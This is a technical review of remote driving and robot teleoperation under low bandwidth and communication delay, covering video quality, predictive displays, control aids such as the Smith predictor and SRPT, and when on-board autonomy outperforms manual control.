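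The other two null results are weaker evidence than they appear. The situation-awareness questions were basic, such as how many right turns the soldier had made, and French and colleagues concede that their measures may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference.

Drivers can also tolerate a large loss of sharpness. McGovern reports that Sandia's operators could still travel along well-marked roads without obstacles when faulty links made the picture extremely poor. Resolution did appear to matter off the road or among obstacles of many sizes, because the driver had to pick out the best path. Schoeneman, in *Land vehicle teleoperation under conditions of reduced video resolution*, reduced both sharpness and frame rate, and suggests that remote driving might need only a twenty-eighth of normal video bandwidth. That estimate relies heavily on the drivers' own opinions, and people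 may still feel in control well after their driving has become worse.

### Judging distance, speed and slope

People judge their speed partly from how the ground moves past them. In video of only a few frames per second, the ground appears to jump instead of moving smoothly. Van Erp and Padmos (2003), as summarised in the Army review, suggest that frame rates below 10 fps may impair the perception of speed and motion, and that a low frame rate may also affect braking.

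Better video may help operators less with judging distance. *Vision system testing for teleoperated vehicles*, a Sandia report, found that people typically overestimated distances. When they misjudged whether they could pass between two objects, they tended to think the gap was wider than it was. McGovern suggests a cause unrelated to bandwidth. Sandia's screens showed the scene at 0.4 to 0.7 times its natural size, which makes things look farther away. An image enlarged by about 25% should give better results.

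In virtual environments people make the opposite error and underestimate distances. Thompson and colleagues (2004) found this error whether the scene consisted of photographs or wireframe drawings, which also suggests that a designer can't correct distance errors just by sending a sharper picture.

Ditches and slopes caused more serious trouble at Sandia. On the screen, a small ditch looked like a patch of differently coloured ground until the vehicle hit it. All nine accidents that McGovern lists for driving by camera were rollovers of the same small all-terrain vehicle, eight of them on a motocross track. Each rollover surprised the operator, who had only the video and the sound of the engine, with nothing on the control unit to show how far the vehicle was tilting. Sending a tilt reading would take only a tiny fraction of the bandwidth that video uses.

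### Finding a target and identifying it

A poor link doesn't necessarily make people miss targets. In *Human-robot interaction in the context of simulated route reconnaissance missions* (Chen, Durlach and colleagues, 2008), participants looked for targets along a route using simulated vehicles, one of which they drove by hand. Neither a slower video feed nor a 250 ms delay between the driver's command and the vehicle's reaction significantly changed how many targets they detected.

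This null result deserves some weight because the measure could register a difference. Participants detected the fewest targets when they were driving by hand, probably because driving took up their attention. Their ratings of the system's usability also changed with the link, which suggests that they noticed the changes. If slow video had reduced detection as much as driving by hand did, the experiment would probably have shown it.

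The evidence counts against a large effect, but a moderate one could have gone undetected. An experiment that compares two separate groups needs about 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Fewer are enough if everyone tries both conditions, but experiments on robot operators are often very small. According to the Army review, a 2005 report by the same four researchers found that target detection was somewhat worse at 5 fps, but the difference was not statistically significant.

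A low frame rate should have only a small effect on spotting a stationary target. A target that stays in view for four seconds appears in 20 frames even at 5 fps, and the operator needs only one good frame. The number of pixels on the target matters more, especially when the operator has to identify it.

Suppose a camera with a 48.6-degree view, like the one on French and colleagues' robot, sends a picture 320 pixels wide. These are the widths of three objects on the screen:

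| Object | At 10 metres | At 50 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Track, 3 m wide | 106 pixels | 21 pixels |
| Person, 0.5 m wide | 18 pixels | 3.5 pixels |
| Strap on a vest, 5 cm wide | 1.8 pixels | 0.35 pixels |

The driver can follow the track at either distance, because its edges run through much of the picture and a blur in one place does little harm. Identifying a figure is harder. French and colleagues' plywood soldiers differed from their plywood civilians only in wearing a load-bearing vest, and at 50 metres a strap of that vest would be about a third of a pixel wide. An operator could see the figure well enough to avoid running it over but would have little basis for deciding whether to treat it as an enemy.

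Driving and making a decision about a target call for different uses of the same bandwidth. The 4.9 Mbit/s that carries 8 small frames per second could instead carry one frame per second of about 905 by 679 pixels. A person at 50 metres would then be 10 pixels wide. Driving at speed on one frame per second would be reckless, but a robot that can stop can send a sharp still picture before anyone makes a decision about the target.

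Colour can matter as well as sharpness. Orange traffic cones tended to disappear on Sandia's black-and-white screens, and the staff had to cover them with white paper so that drivers could see them.

### Keeping one's bearings

An operator may see every object clearly and still not know where the camera is. Darken and colleagues tested this with 40 military officers and a recording of a walk through an office building. Four groups watched the video at different data rates, from 1.5 Mbit/s to 20 kbit/s, and marked the camera's position on a floor plan every 15 seconds. A fifth group walked the route themselves. All five groups also had to look for objects, such as a fire extinguisher and a floor safe, and identify the room each one was in.

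The walkers found every object, but very few of the people who watched the video did, even at the highest data rate. Following the route apparently took all of the viewers' attention. The walkers could also turn their heads to search, which the viewers could not have done at any data rate.

Many viewers lost track of the route at the same point, where the camera tilted towards the floor and turned quickly as it left a room. Viewers with little bandwidth often stayed lost until the end, while those with more coped better. At 1.4 fps there are 0.7 seconds between frames, so a quick turn can fall entirely between two of them, leaving the viewer with nothing to connect one view to the next.

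Darken and colleagues conclude that a higher data rate reduces errors. Their main statistical test only weakly supports this, because each group had only about eight people and the test included the walkers, who did far better than everyone else. Results at the two highest data rates did not differ significantly, although the higher rate had about seven times as many bits per frame. The results at the fast turn are better evidence that very low frame rates do harm.

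Unlike these viewers, drivers know which way they have just steered. Sandia's drivers still often got lost on the motocross track and couldn't find their way back to the start, even with landmarks and a map.

### When the picture freezes

Massimino and Sheridan, like French and colleagues, removed frames at regular intervals, so their operators always knew roughly when the next one would come. A failing link drops frames less predictably. Chen, Haas and colleagues summarise a review of 15 kinds of ground robot in which Carlson and Murphy (2004) found that limited bandwidth often made the video drop out or fill with static. Communication was especially troublesome when the robot was out of the operator's line of sight.

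The longest gap between frames is a better guide to the danger than the average frame rate, because the average can stay high even when the video freezes. A stream that runs at 30 fps for nine seconds and then stops for one second averages 27 fps, well above every threshold in the experiments. During that second, a truck at 30 km/h travels more than eight metres.

Compression can make the damage from a brief loss last longer. Most frames describe only changes to earlier ones, so a missing piece can spoil every frame until the next complete image arrives. Sending complete images more often shortens the damage but uses more bandwidth.

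Until a good picture arrives, the control unit can hold the last good one, show the damaged one, or fill in the missing part from earlier frames. Filling in the missing part gives the most convincing picture and may be the most dangerous choice, because if someone steps onto the track during the gap, the earlier frames still show an empty track. Holding the last picture has a similar drawback unless the screen shows how old it is, since a frozen view of a clear road looks just like a current one.

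Almeida, Menezes and Dias (2020) point out in *Interface Transparency Issues in Teleoperation* that skilled people can work through momentary failures of visual feedback because they remember the sequence of actions, can predict the results, and can use other senses, such as touch. A remote driver usually has to rely mostly on memory, which may be good enough for half a second on a straight, familiar track but not at a bend where something may have moved.

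## Can displays and control aids make up for delay?

An operator who keeps driving from memory while the picture is frozen is predicting where the vehicle has gone. A computer in the control unit can usually predict this more precisely because it records every command and when it was sent. Engineers use these predictions to improve the operator's display. They have also changed what the operator sends so that a late command does less harm.

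### Drawing the vehicle where it is now

A predictive display estimates the vehicle's present position and draws it over the delayed video, often as an outline of the vehicle on the road ahead. To make the estimate, the computer starts from the last position, heading and speed that the vehicle reported. It then applies the commands that have taken effect since that report, using a model of how the vehicle responds to them.

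Suppose a truck is driving straight at 10 metres per second and its video is 0.5 seconds old. The truck is already 5 metres ahead of where the video shows it, so the computer draws the outline there. If commands take another 0.1 seconds to reach the truck, it will be 6 metres ahead before the driver's steering takes effect. A designer may prefer to draw the outline at 6 metres, since that is the first point where the driver can change the truck's path.

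On a bend the computer also has to predict the truck's heading. If the truck is turning at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second, then in half a second its heading changes by almost 6 degrees and it moves about 25 cm sideways.

The computer can show the whole scene as it would look from the predicted position, instead of drawing an outline on the old picture. Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues used this method in their simulator in *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*. It looks more like ordinary driving, but on a real vehicle the computer has to make the new view from an older image, and whatever was behind a wall in that image remains unknown. *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* (2026), a review, describes a system for delays of 250 to 500 ms that estimates the depth of everything in a single camera image, turns the image into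 a cloud of points and redraws it from the new viewpoint.

### The Smith predictor

No model of a vehicle is exact, and small errors add up if the computer never corrects them. The Smith predictor, which O. J. Smith introduced in 1957, corrects the model with each delayed report. Prakash, Vignati and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle Teleoperation*, apply it to remote driving. With their terms multiplied out, the position on the driver's screen is

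Xₚ = P′δ − P′δ·e^(−τs) + Pδ·e^(−τs)

Here δ is the steering command, P is the real vehicle, P′ is the model of it, and τ is the round-trip delay. The factor e^(−τs) represents a delay of τ seconds. The computer takes the model's current position, subtracts the model's position τ seconds ago, and adds the vehicle's position in the latest delayed report.

If the delay is 0.6 seconds, the model might estimate that the truck is at the 104-metre mark now and was at 98 metres when it sent its latest report. The report gives that earlier position as 100 metres, so the model was 2 metres behind. The screen adds this difference to the current estimate and shows the truck at 104 + (100 − 98) = 106 metres. The only remaining errors are those from the last 0.6 seconds.

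If the model were perfect, the last two terms would cancel and the driver could steer as though the link had no delay. The truck would still carry out each command late, but the delay would no longer make the steering unstable. In the steering equation for a driver working from delayed images, τ would include only the driver's reaction time.

This arrangement fails when a gust of wind pushes the truck sideways. The model doesn't account for wind, so the outline stays on course until a report of the drift arrives from the truck. The driver's correction then takes more time to reach the truck.

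### Sending a short path instead of a steering angle

Prakash and colleagues propose successive reference-pose tracking (SRPT), which divides the work differently between the control station and the vehicle. About 30 times a second, the station sends the vehicle a target position and heading roughly one second ahead of it. A controller on the vehicle works out the steering and speed needed to get there. This controller reads the vehicle's own sensors without any network delay, so it can start to counter a gust before the operator sees the effect.

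The operator still turns an ordinary steering wheel. Turning it swings an outline of the vehicle left or right on the screen, and the outline's place on the road becomes the target. The outline has to lie far enough ahead to cover both the delay and the controller's one-second horizon. At speed V, its distance from the vehicle in the delayed picture is

L = V × (τ + 1 second)

At 22 km/h with a delay of 0.27 seconds, that is nearly eight metres.

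To compare the two methods, Prakash and colleagues had researchers drive a simulated car around a 438-metre track at a target speed of 22 km/h. Each drove three laps with no delay, three with an unaided delay of about 0.27 seconds, three with a Smith predictor and three with SRPT. The analysis covers 17 drivers. An eighteenth, who had never driven a car, couldn't follow the path. The table gives the reduction in deviation from the centre line compared with unaided driving under delay:

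| Part of the track | Smith predictor | SRPT | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry bends (two sections) | 54% and 59% | 59% and 62% | 40% and 47% |
| Double lane change | 71% | 72% | 61% |
| Wet bend | 50% | 74% | 62% |
| Strong crosswind | 22% | 66% | 56% |
| Slalom | 72% | 84% | 77% |

The methods performed similarly on a dry road without wind. In the crosswind, the Smith predictor lost much of its benefit, while SRPT kept most of its own.

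SRPT also slows the car when a manoeuvre needs more time, so some of its advantage may come from driving more slowly. This probably matters in the slalom, which took noticeably longer with SRPT, but it can't explain much of the crosswind result, where times hardly differed. The table also shows that drivers using the Smith predictor kept closer to the line on dry bends than drivers with no delay. Removing delay can't explain that, so the percentages must partly reflect something else about how people drove with each display.

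Prakash, Vignati and Sabbioni (2023), in *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation*, repeated the comparison using software instead of human drivers, at delays of 250 to 350 ms. SRPT followed the track about equally well with and without delay, though at 26 km/h it took 25% longer in the slalom. Unlike people, the software drivers did not adapt their steering to the delay, so the unaided results probably exaggerate the harm delay causes.

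With SRPT, the operator still decides where the vehicle goes from one second to the next. Assigning the vehicle a whole task, such as reaching the end of the track, gives it much more control.

### Limiting the harm a late command can do

A third approach is to accept that the operator will make mistakes under delay and try to limit the consequences. Witus, Hunt and Janicki (2011) call this latency protection in *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications*. They demonstrated it on a PackBot 510, a tracked bomb-disposal robot then in use in war zones.

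One control aid filters the joystick commands. An operator who sees no response tends to push harder or jab the stick repeatedly, and the robot later carries out every jab. The filter smooths these inputs into a gentler movement but slightly slows the response.

They also limited the speed the operator could command, with a lower limit at longer delays. A simple rule of this kind would cap the distance the robot covers during one delay. If that cap is one metre, the robot may travel at 2 metres per second with a 0.5-second delay, but only at 0.5 metres per second with a 2-second delay.

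Finally, the robot made an emergency stop when the operator's commands and the video were out of phase, for example when the operator steered hard left while the picture showed the robot swinging right. This mismatch is typical of a driver who is overcorrecting, and stopping breaks the cycle of overcorrection. But a driver weaving correctly between two obstacles produces the same mismatch for the length of the delay. To avoid false alarms, a designer has to let the mismatch continue for at least that long before triggering a stop, while the robot keeps moving.

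Witus and colleagues combined these protective measures with two predictive displays. Both displays showed the effect of commands still on their way to the robot, one with icons and the other by warping the picture. The protective measures have the advantage of working without an accurate forecast of the robot's path.

### How much performance do drivers get back?

Zheng and colleagues ran one of the more demanding tests, with U.S. Army funding. Nineteen people drove a simulated military truck along an 810-metre track with six bends, as fast and as close to the centre line as they could. The round-trip delay was about 0.9 seconds, with 0.3 seconds on commands to the truck and 0.6 seconds on the data and video it sent back. After an hour of training, each person drove three runs in each of seven conditions.

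The basic predictor needs no model of the truck. It takes the rate at which a signal, such as the truck's position, was changing when the delayed message left, and corrects this by the amount that its own earlier prediction missed:

dŷ/dt = (rate of change of y at t − τ) + λ × [ y(t − τ) − ŷ(t − τ) ]

Here y is the true signal, ŷ is the prediction, and λ is the strength of the correction. With a constant delay τ, λτ has to stay below π/2 or the predictions swing more and more widely. Like a driver steering by delayed video, the predictor has to make weaker corrections when the delay is longer, so it follows quick changes less well. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues compensated for only 0.3 of the 0.6 seconds of delay in the truck's reports.

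An improved version blended the predicted heading with one calculated from the driver's steering, since an earlier trial had found that people notice errors in heading most. These are the averages for constant delay, combined from the results for skilled and less skilled drivers. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy as the area between the truck's path and the centre line, and dividing that by the length of the track gives an average distance:

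| Condition | Time | Average distance from centre line | Average steering-wheel angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 60.1 s | 0.77 m | 36.6° |
| Delay, no aid | 63.4 s | 1.68 m | 44.7° |
| Delay, basic predictor | 62.8 s | 1.36 m | 39.6° |
| Delay, blended predictor | 61.8 s | 1.16 m | 39.0° |

The blended predictor recovered about half of the lost time and somewhat more than half of the lost accuracy, and it eliminated about 70% of the extra steering. Skilled drivers did not consistently benefit more than the others.

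These are good results, but the conditions favoured the predictor. The simulator could draw a perfect view from any predicted position, which a real camera can't do. No messages were lost, and when the team varied the delay, its standard deviation was less than a tenth of its average. The averages also describe people who could already cope. Three other volunteers were left out of the analysis, two of them because they still struggled after the training, especially when driving under delay without an aid.

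A separate simulation by Brudnak (2016) found that a predictive display gave a benefit of similar size at a delay of 500 ms, according to *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025). The delay cut drivers' speed by 30% and increased their deviation from the path by 148%. With the display, speed rose by 29% and deviation fell by 35% from those delayed levels. Drivers then reached about 90% of their undelayed speed, but still strayed about 1.6 times as far from the path as they did without delay.

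At short delays, there may be no lost performance for displays and control aids to recover. In the main experiment of the 2025 article, 29 students drove through a simulated city with pedestrians, traffic lights and other cars. They did not perform significantly worse with a delay of 150 ms than with 50 ms, and a predictive display did not help. This fits with Chen and colleagues' finding that performance first fell between 200 and 300 ms. Similarly, *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023), which used drivers' eye movements to help predict their intended path, reports better handling and a lower mental burden when the delay exceeded 200 ms.

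However, the 2025 article also describes an experiment by Prakash and colleagues in which a predictive display significantly reduced path deviation at delays of only 70 to 150 ms. The drivers had to follow bends and lane changes at 10 km/h, and path deviation can show small improvements that counts of crashes and wrong turns would miss. A display might well help someone follow a path more closely at a delay of 150 ms without making a trip through a city any safer.

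Long delays are a better test of which information operators need. In *Every Move You Make*, Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026) had 24 novices drive a small simulated robot across moon-like terrain with a 2.56-second delay, the minimum time for a signal to travel to the Moon and back. Everyone tried four displays: the delayed video alone and with each of three additions.

A network timeline showed each key press moving towards the moment when its effect would appear. A path display instead drew where the waiting commands would take the robot. For each command, the computer found the robot's speed and rate of turn from the speeds of its left and right wheels and the distance d between them,

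v = (v_L + v_R)/2  and  ω = (v_R − v_L)/d,

and added up the resulting movements. An envelope display drew a wider region around this path to show how far slopes and wheel slip could push the robot off it in the worst case.

The path display significantly shortened the task and reduced the operators' reliance on move-and-wait. The timeline had no measurable effect, so knowing when a command would take effect was little help without seeing where it would take the robot. The path display helped even though its calculation ignored the simulated robot's slip, so an inexact prediction can still be useful.

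### Feeling better and driving better

The envelope display lowered the operators' mental load but did not significantly improve their performance, even though it contained the same central path as the path-only display. Perhaps the wide region both reassured people and made them cautious. The result shows why an experimenter shouldn't treat a lower workload rating as evidence of better driving, though with 24 participants it doesn't establish that the envelope is worse than the path alone.

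In *A low-cost predictive display for teleoperation*, Dybvik, Løland and colleagues (2021) had 57 people steer a vehicle into a marked zone with a delay of 700 ms. A simple predictive display raised their performance by 20%, and by nearly twice as much for regular gamers. Overall workload did not change significantly, but participants felt less frustrated and thought they had done better.

Gains in comfort may also fail to carry over from a simulator. *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* (2026) tested an aid that rescales an operator's hand movements under delay. The aid substantially reduced workload in a purely simulated task but made no overall difference in a real setting, although a version tuned to the individual produced a lower workload there than a generic one.

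Force feedback can make a delay feel shorter. The usual way to keep it stable over a slow link is to add damping, which makes contact harder to feel. A computer beside the operator can instead simulate the forces, so the operator feels an object's weight as soon as the hand moves, before the picture arrives. In a study by Du and colleagues (2023), people who received this immediate feedback perceived a shorter delay, placed objects more accurately and finished sooner.

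Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Brain Functional Connectivity under Teleoperation Latency*, tested 41 students who moved cubes with a simulated robot arm. The students performed best with no delay and worst when both the touch feedback and the picture were late. Average coordination between brain regions, which the researchers connect with mental load, rose under delay, and immediate touch feedback reduced it.

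The comparison is flawed, however, because commands took 150 ms to reach the robot when touch and picture were both late, but almost no time when touch was immediate. The picture therefore arrived 150 ms sooner too, which may explain some of the improvement. Simulated touch also offers less to someone driving a vehicle, who relies mainly on sight.

### Where prediction breaks down

Mud, ice and loose gravel are hard on any predictor that assumes a firm road. Suppose the model has the truck turning at 0.2 radians per second, but its wheels slip and it turns at only 0.1. At 10 metres per second, the sideways error after t seconds is about

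½ × 10 × 0.1 × t²

That is 12.5 cm after half a second, 50 cm after one second and 2 metres after two. On a track three metres wide, a truck two metres wide has 50 cm to spare on each side. With a one-second delay, the outline could be in the middle of the track while the real truck was at the edge.

A better model helps some operators, but perhaps not all. *Physics-Informed LSTM-Based Delay Compensation Framework for Teleoperated UGVs* (2024) tested a predictor that combined a physical model with a neural network. Delay slowed every operator, but the predictor significantly improved completion times for only two.

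People and other vehicles are a more serious problem, because a predictive display predicts only the motion of the operator's own vehicle. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 70 cm in half a second. If the computer takes a picture that is half a second old and redraws it from the truck's new position, the person still appears where they were when the picture was taken.

No display can shorten the time it takes to respond to something new. If someone steps in front of the truck, the image takes 0.5 seconds to reach the driver and the braking command takes 0.1 seconds to return. The truck travels 6 metres during these delays, and further while the driver reacts and the truck brakes. The driving experiments that found large gains mostly had people follow a fixed course, so they didn't test responses to sudden obstacles. The truck can brake sooner only if it detects the person and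 brakes without waiting for the driver.

If the link fails completely, prediction can become misleading. The control unit receives no new reports, so it can't correct the model or confirm which commands arrived. Unless the designer prevents it, the outline keeps responding smoothly to the steering wheel while the truck does something else. With the same slip as before, the outline would be about 12 metres off after five seconds, even if every command had got through.

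If the link fails, SRPT gives the vehicle a little time because it already has a target about one second ahead, or some six metres at 22 km/h. After that the vehicle needs its own instructions, so Prakash and colleagues call for an emergency stop if the network fails. The control unit should also remove the outline once the last report is too old to support it, so that the driver doesn't keep steering by an outline that may no longer match the vehicle's position.

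## When does autonomy do better than remote control?

A vehicle that makes an emergency stop about a second after its link fails may be safe, but it does no work until contact returns. To keep working, it needs instructions that cover a longer period and the ability to carry them out alone. But software may do the job more slowly than a person with a good link, or get stuck where a person would not. Autonomy is worth having when the link is bad enough, or the software good enough, to outweigh these drawbacks.

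### How long can the operator look away?

Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University developed a way to measure how much attention a robot needs, using interaction time and neglect time. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) defines interaction time as how long the operator takes to grasp the robot's situation, decide what it should do and enter the instruction. It defines neglect time, a measure of neglect tolerance, as the average time the operator can ignore the robot before its expected performance falls below a chosen threshold.

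If the operator of a supply robot spends 10 seconds drawing the next stretch of its route, and the robot then drives acceptably for 60 seconds, the robot needs the operator's attention for one-seventh of the time. With a joystick, the same operator could look away for only a few seconds. Those 60 seconds are the robot's neglect time, which also matters to anyone supervising several vehicles because it can be spent on the others.

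Every steering correction to a teleoperated robot comes from the operator, so the corrections stop if the operator looks away or the link drops. A robot under supervisory control makes its own corrections and can continue.

For example, suppose the supply robot is driving at two metres per second on a track with a metre to spare on each side. Contact lapses just as it enters a bend with a radius of 20 metres. If the robot keeps driving straight ahead, after t seconds it is off the line by about

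(2t)² / (2 × 20) = 0.1t² metres

When contact lapses, the joystick-driven robot leaves the track after 3.2 seconds. A robot that can follow the track by itself to a point 120 metres ahead can keep driving for a minute. The designer could prevent the crash by making the joystick-driven robot stop when contact lapses, but it would then stop making progress immediately.

Neglect time is an imperfect guide to how long a robot can cope with link loss, because an operator can't choose to turn back to the robot during an outage. The robot may also have used up some of its neglect time before the link failed. If the link fails 50 seconds after the last instruction, a robot with a neglect time of 60 seconds has only 10 seconds left. An operator who expects outages should therefore send new instructions well before the robot needs them.

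Two robots with the same neglect time can also perform very differently within it. Crandall and Cummings therefore suggest calculating the average performance during neglect as well:

average performance = (1/NT) ∫₀ᴺᵀ E[NI(t)] dt

Here NT is the neglect time, NI(t) is the robot's performance t seconds after the operator turned away, and E is the expected value. If performance falls steadily from 100% to a threshold of 50% over 60 seconds, the average is 75%. If it stays at 100% for 55 seconds and falls to 50% in the last five, the average is about 98%. Even this average may not reveal rare disasters, because a robot that drives into a ditch on one trip in 20 can still have an excellent average if it does well on the rest.

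To measure neglect, an experimenter has to draw the operator's attention away from the robot by a known amount. *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (Crandall, 2003) did this by giving four people sums to solve, with five seconds for each, while they drove a robot around a university building. A neglect-tolerant control method keeps performance up as the operator spends more time on sums and leaves the robot to itself. Crandall considers pure teleoperation unsuitable for many applications because it tolerates so little neglect.

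### The delay at which autonomy wins

Neglect tolerance describes how a vehicle performs without the operator's attention or a link. When the link works but is slow, the choice between manual control and autonomy depends mainly on time.

Take a hypothetical robot that has to cross a cluttered yard. By hand, with no delay, this takes 60 seconds. Under delay the operator has to stop and wait 20 times, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, so by the move-and-wait formula the trip takes

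60 + 20 × (0.2 + delay) seconds

The robot's software always takes 100 seconds, because it steers without using the link. With a one-second delay, manual control takes 84 seconds and is faster. With a three-second delay it takes 124 seconds and is slower. The two are equal at 1.8 seconds. In general, the crossover delay is

d* = (A − T₀)/n − r

where A is the time the software takes, T₀ is the manual time without delay, n is the number of waits and r is the reaction time. The formula shows how the crossover moves when the machine or the yard changes:

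| Situation | Manual time without delay | Waits | Autonomous time | Crossover delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original yard | 60 s | 20 | 100 s | 1.8 s |
| Same yard, better software | 60 s | 20 | 80 s | 0.8 s |
| Narrow gaps that the software handles well | 60 s | 40 | 100 s | 0.8 s |
| Rubble that confuses the software | 90 s | 30 | 240 s | 4.8 s |

Better software always lowers the crossover, but a harder environment can raise or lower it. Narrow gaps lower it, as long as the software can handle them, because the operator has to make more corrections and wait after each one. Rubble raises it in this example because it slows the software far more than it slows the operator.

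The calculation so far assumes that the software always succeeds. Suppose instead that on one run in four it fails after 100 seconds, and the operator then has to do the whole task by hand. The average time with autonomy becomes

100 + 0.25 × (64 + 20 × delay) = 116 + 5 × delay

and the crossover rises from 1.8 to about 3.5 seconds. If the software fails half the time, the crossover is 6.8 seconds. Failures are even more costly when the link is down completely, because the operator can't rescue the robot at all.

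### A measured example

In the mid-2000s, NASA engineers compared remote control with autonomy using Robonaut, a humanoid robot with two arms and five-fingered hands. *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, by Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues, describes trials in which the robot had to grasp a fixed handrail like those on the outside of the International Space Station. In some trials an operator controlled the robot directly, first with no delay and then with a round-trip delay of two seconds. In others the robot found and grasped the handrail by itself, using stereo cameras.

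| Method | Time to grasp | Time in contact | Highest force | Force added up over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, no delay | 25 s | 10 s | 117 N | 542 N·s |
| By hand, 2 s delay | 48 s | 23 s | 137 N | 1,308 N·s |
| Automatic | 35 s | 25 s | 28 N | 330 N·s |

The operator was faster than the software with no delay and slower with a two-second delay, so the crossover must lie somewhere between the two. A straight line between the two manual times reaches the software's time of 35 seconds at a delay of about 0.9 seconds. That estimate is rough because it uses only two points, especially since people change how they work as the delay grows.

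If the main concern is damage to the handrail, however, the automatic grasp was the better choice even when the operator had no delay, because it was much gentler than the operator's.

Delay barely changed how hard the operator pressed. The average force, calculated by dividing the last column by the contact time, was 54 newtons without delay and 57 with it. The total more than doubled because the hand stayed in contact longer. The operator also worked from vision alone, and force feedback might have narrowed the gap with the software.

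The automatic time of 35 seconds was achieved with the cameras and software of its day, and newer ones could shorten it. A better headset and gloves could also shorten the operator's 25 seconds, but that time depended on a person's eyes and hands too, which don't improve from year to year. A robot that could do the job in 20 seconds would be faster than this operator at any delay.

### Two seconds and ten seconds

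In later work, NASA's robotics engineers used a simple rule to choose a control method based on the delay. *Forming Human-Robot Teams Across Time and Space* (Hambuchen, Burridge and colleagues, 2012) describes the rule. At delays under 2 seconds, an operator can control the robot by hand. Between 2 and 10 seconds, a person can still interact with the robot as it works, but the robot needs some autonomy. Above 10 seconds, it usually needs full autonomy.

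This is a useful rule for engineers, but experiments have produced exceptions in both directions. In the handrail experiment, the software beat the operator at a delay of exactly 2 seconds and probably at some shorter ones. In 1999, operators on the ground used force-feedback control to complete a peg-in-hole task with a robot arm on the Japanese satellite ETS-VII, despite a delay of 7 seconds. Operators can do a slow, careful task in a well-understood setting by remote control at delays that would make driving unworkable.

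In the middle range, much of the lost time comes from the robot standing idle between instructions. Suppose a rover has to make ten 20-second moves with a 5-second delay, and the operator takes 3 seconds to choose each move. If the operator waits to see each move finish before choosing the next, the nine gaps add 72 seconds to the 200 seconds of driving.

NASA's solution was to let the operator queue commands on the robot ahead of time. The operator's screen shows the robot's last reported position, its predicted path through the unfinished commands, and its predicted final position. The operator can try the next command from that final position before sending it. If the queue never runs empty, the nine gaps disappear.

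Unlike a single command, a queue can carry an error from one move into the next. If the rover slips sideways on the second move, the remaining eight start from the wrong place, and the operator won't find out until the report arrives. The operator may also be unable to warn the rover in time about an obstacle that has just come into view. The NASA team therefore makes the robot responsible for its own safety for at least one round trip of the signal.

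### Does autonomy protect against delay?

The crossover calculation assumes that delay harms manual control but does not affect autonomy. Luck and colleagues (2006) tested this assumption for ground robots. *Managing workload in human–robot interaction* (Prewett, Johnson and colleagues, 2010), a review of experiments on robot operators, summarises the results.

Luck and colleagues compared three levels of autonomy in a search-and-rescue task. The operator either drove by hand, drove by hand while the robot could veto dangerous commands, or set waypoints and let the robot drive between them. In two related experiments, they varied the length of the delay and whether it was fixed or variable. Longer delays made operators slower and caused more errors, and operators worked more efficiently when the delay was fixed.

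More autonomy reduced errors and completion times, and it also reduced the effects of delay on the operators. The second finding matters more here, because a general improvement in driving would have helped just as much on a good link. The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't tell from it at what delay one level of autonomy overtook another. It also describes the robot as simulated, although the original paper's title includes the phrase "real world control".

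The result is consistent with how the three levels work. A veto can prevent a late command from causing a collision, but the operator still has to make every turn and wait out the delay with each correction. With waypoints, the operator waits once per waypoint.

One study in the review is an exception to the finding that variable delay is worse than constant delay. Sheik-Nainar, Kaber and Chow (2003) found that people moving through a virtual environment with a head-mounted display did worse when the delay was constant. The other studies that compared the two found constant delay better, so the rule still seems worth keeping, with some caution.

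Autonomy did not do better in every comparison that Prewett and colleagues reviewed. Chen and Joyner (2009) had people operate a ground robot while doing a gunnery task. They did the robot task better when they drove the robot by hand, but their gunnery was worse. Which arrangement was better overall depends on how much the gunnery mattered.

Kaber and colleagues (2000) found that when automation failed unexpectedly, people who had kept more control did best because they understood the situation better. Supervising a capable robot can thus leave the operator poorly prepared to help when the robot needs it. A warning can reduce this problem. Goodrich and colleagues (2007) found that driving by waypoints had an advantage when the robot reported failures, but seriously hindered the operator when the robot did not report them.

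### Sharing the work

Some control modes fall between full remote control and full autonomy. *Experimental Evaluation of Computer-Aided Tele-operation* (Pomranky, Cosenzo and colleagues, 2010) describes U.S. Army tests of several such modes on the TALON, a tracked bomb-disposal robot. Twelve civilians drove it along a marked path and through an obstacle course.

Operators used either the standard controls or one of three aids. A raised camera behind the robot showed it from above, a projected path on the video showed where the current steering would take it, and a waypoint mode let the operator pick points in the image for the robot to drive to. The raised camera gave the fastest times and fewest collisions on the obstacle course. The projected path was best for following the marked route. The waypoint mode, which left the most driving to the robot, was not the best on either task.

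A test with the robot's arm had a similar result. In one mode, the operator clicked on a point in the video and the arm moved near it. In another, called Fly-To, the operator steered the gripper with a joystick while the computer coordinated the joints. Fly-To was better than clicking and better than the standard controls, which made the operator move each joint separately.

These trials compared control modes but did not test them under delay. An operator who has a good link and can see the robot's path has little reason to let slow software drive it. With a three-second delay, the operator would have to wait for every correction, while the waypoint mode would lose only a few seconds per waypoint. Waypoints also free the operator to move or do something else, which a driving test doesn't measure.

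The Robonaut team tried a subtler way of sharing control. The supervisor wore a headset and gloves and reached for a handrail in a virtual copy of the robot's surroundings. As soon as the reach began, software compared it with models of earlier reaches and predicted which handrail the supervisor wanted. The software sent that goal to the robot, which grasped the handrail by itself.

The predictions typically came about five seconds before the supervisor finished the movement, more than enough to make up for a two-second delay. The team ran three trials at each of four delays, from 2 to 10 seconds, and the software predicted the right handrail every time. But the software had only two handrails to choose from, both were where the system expected them, and the supervisor was experienced.

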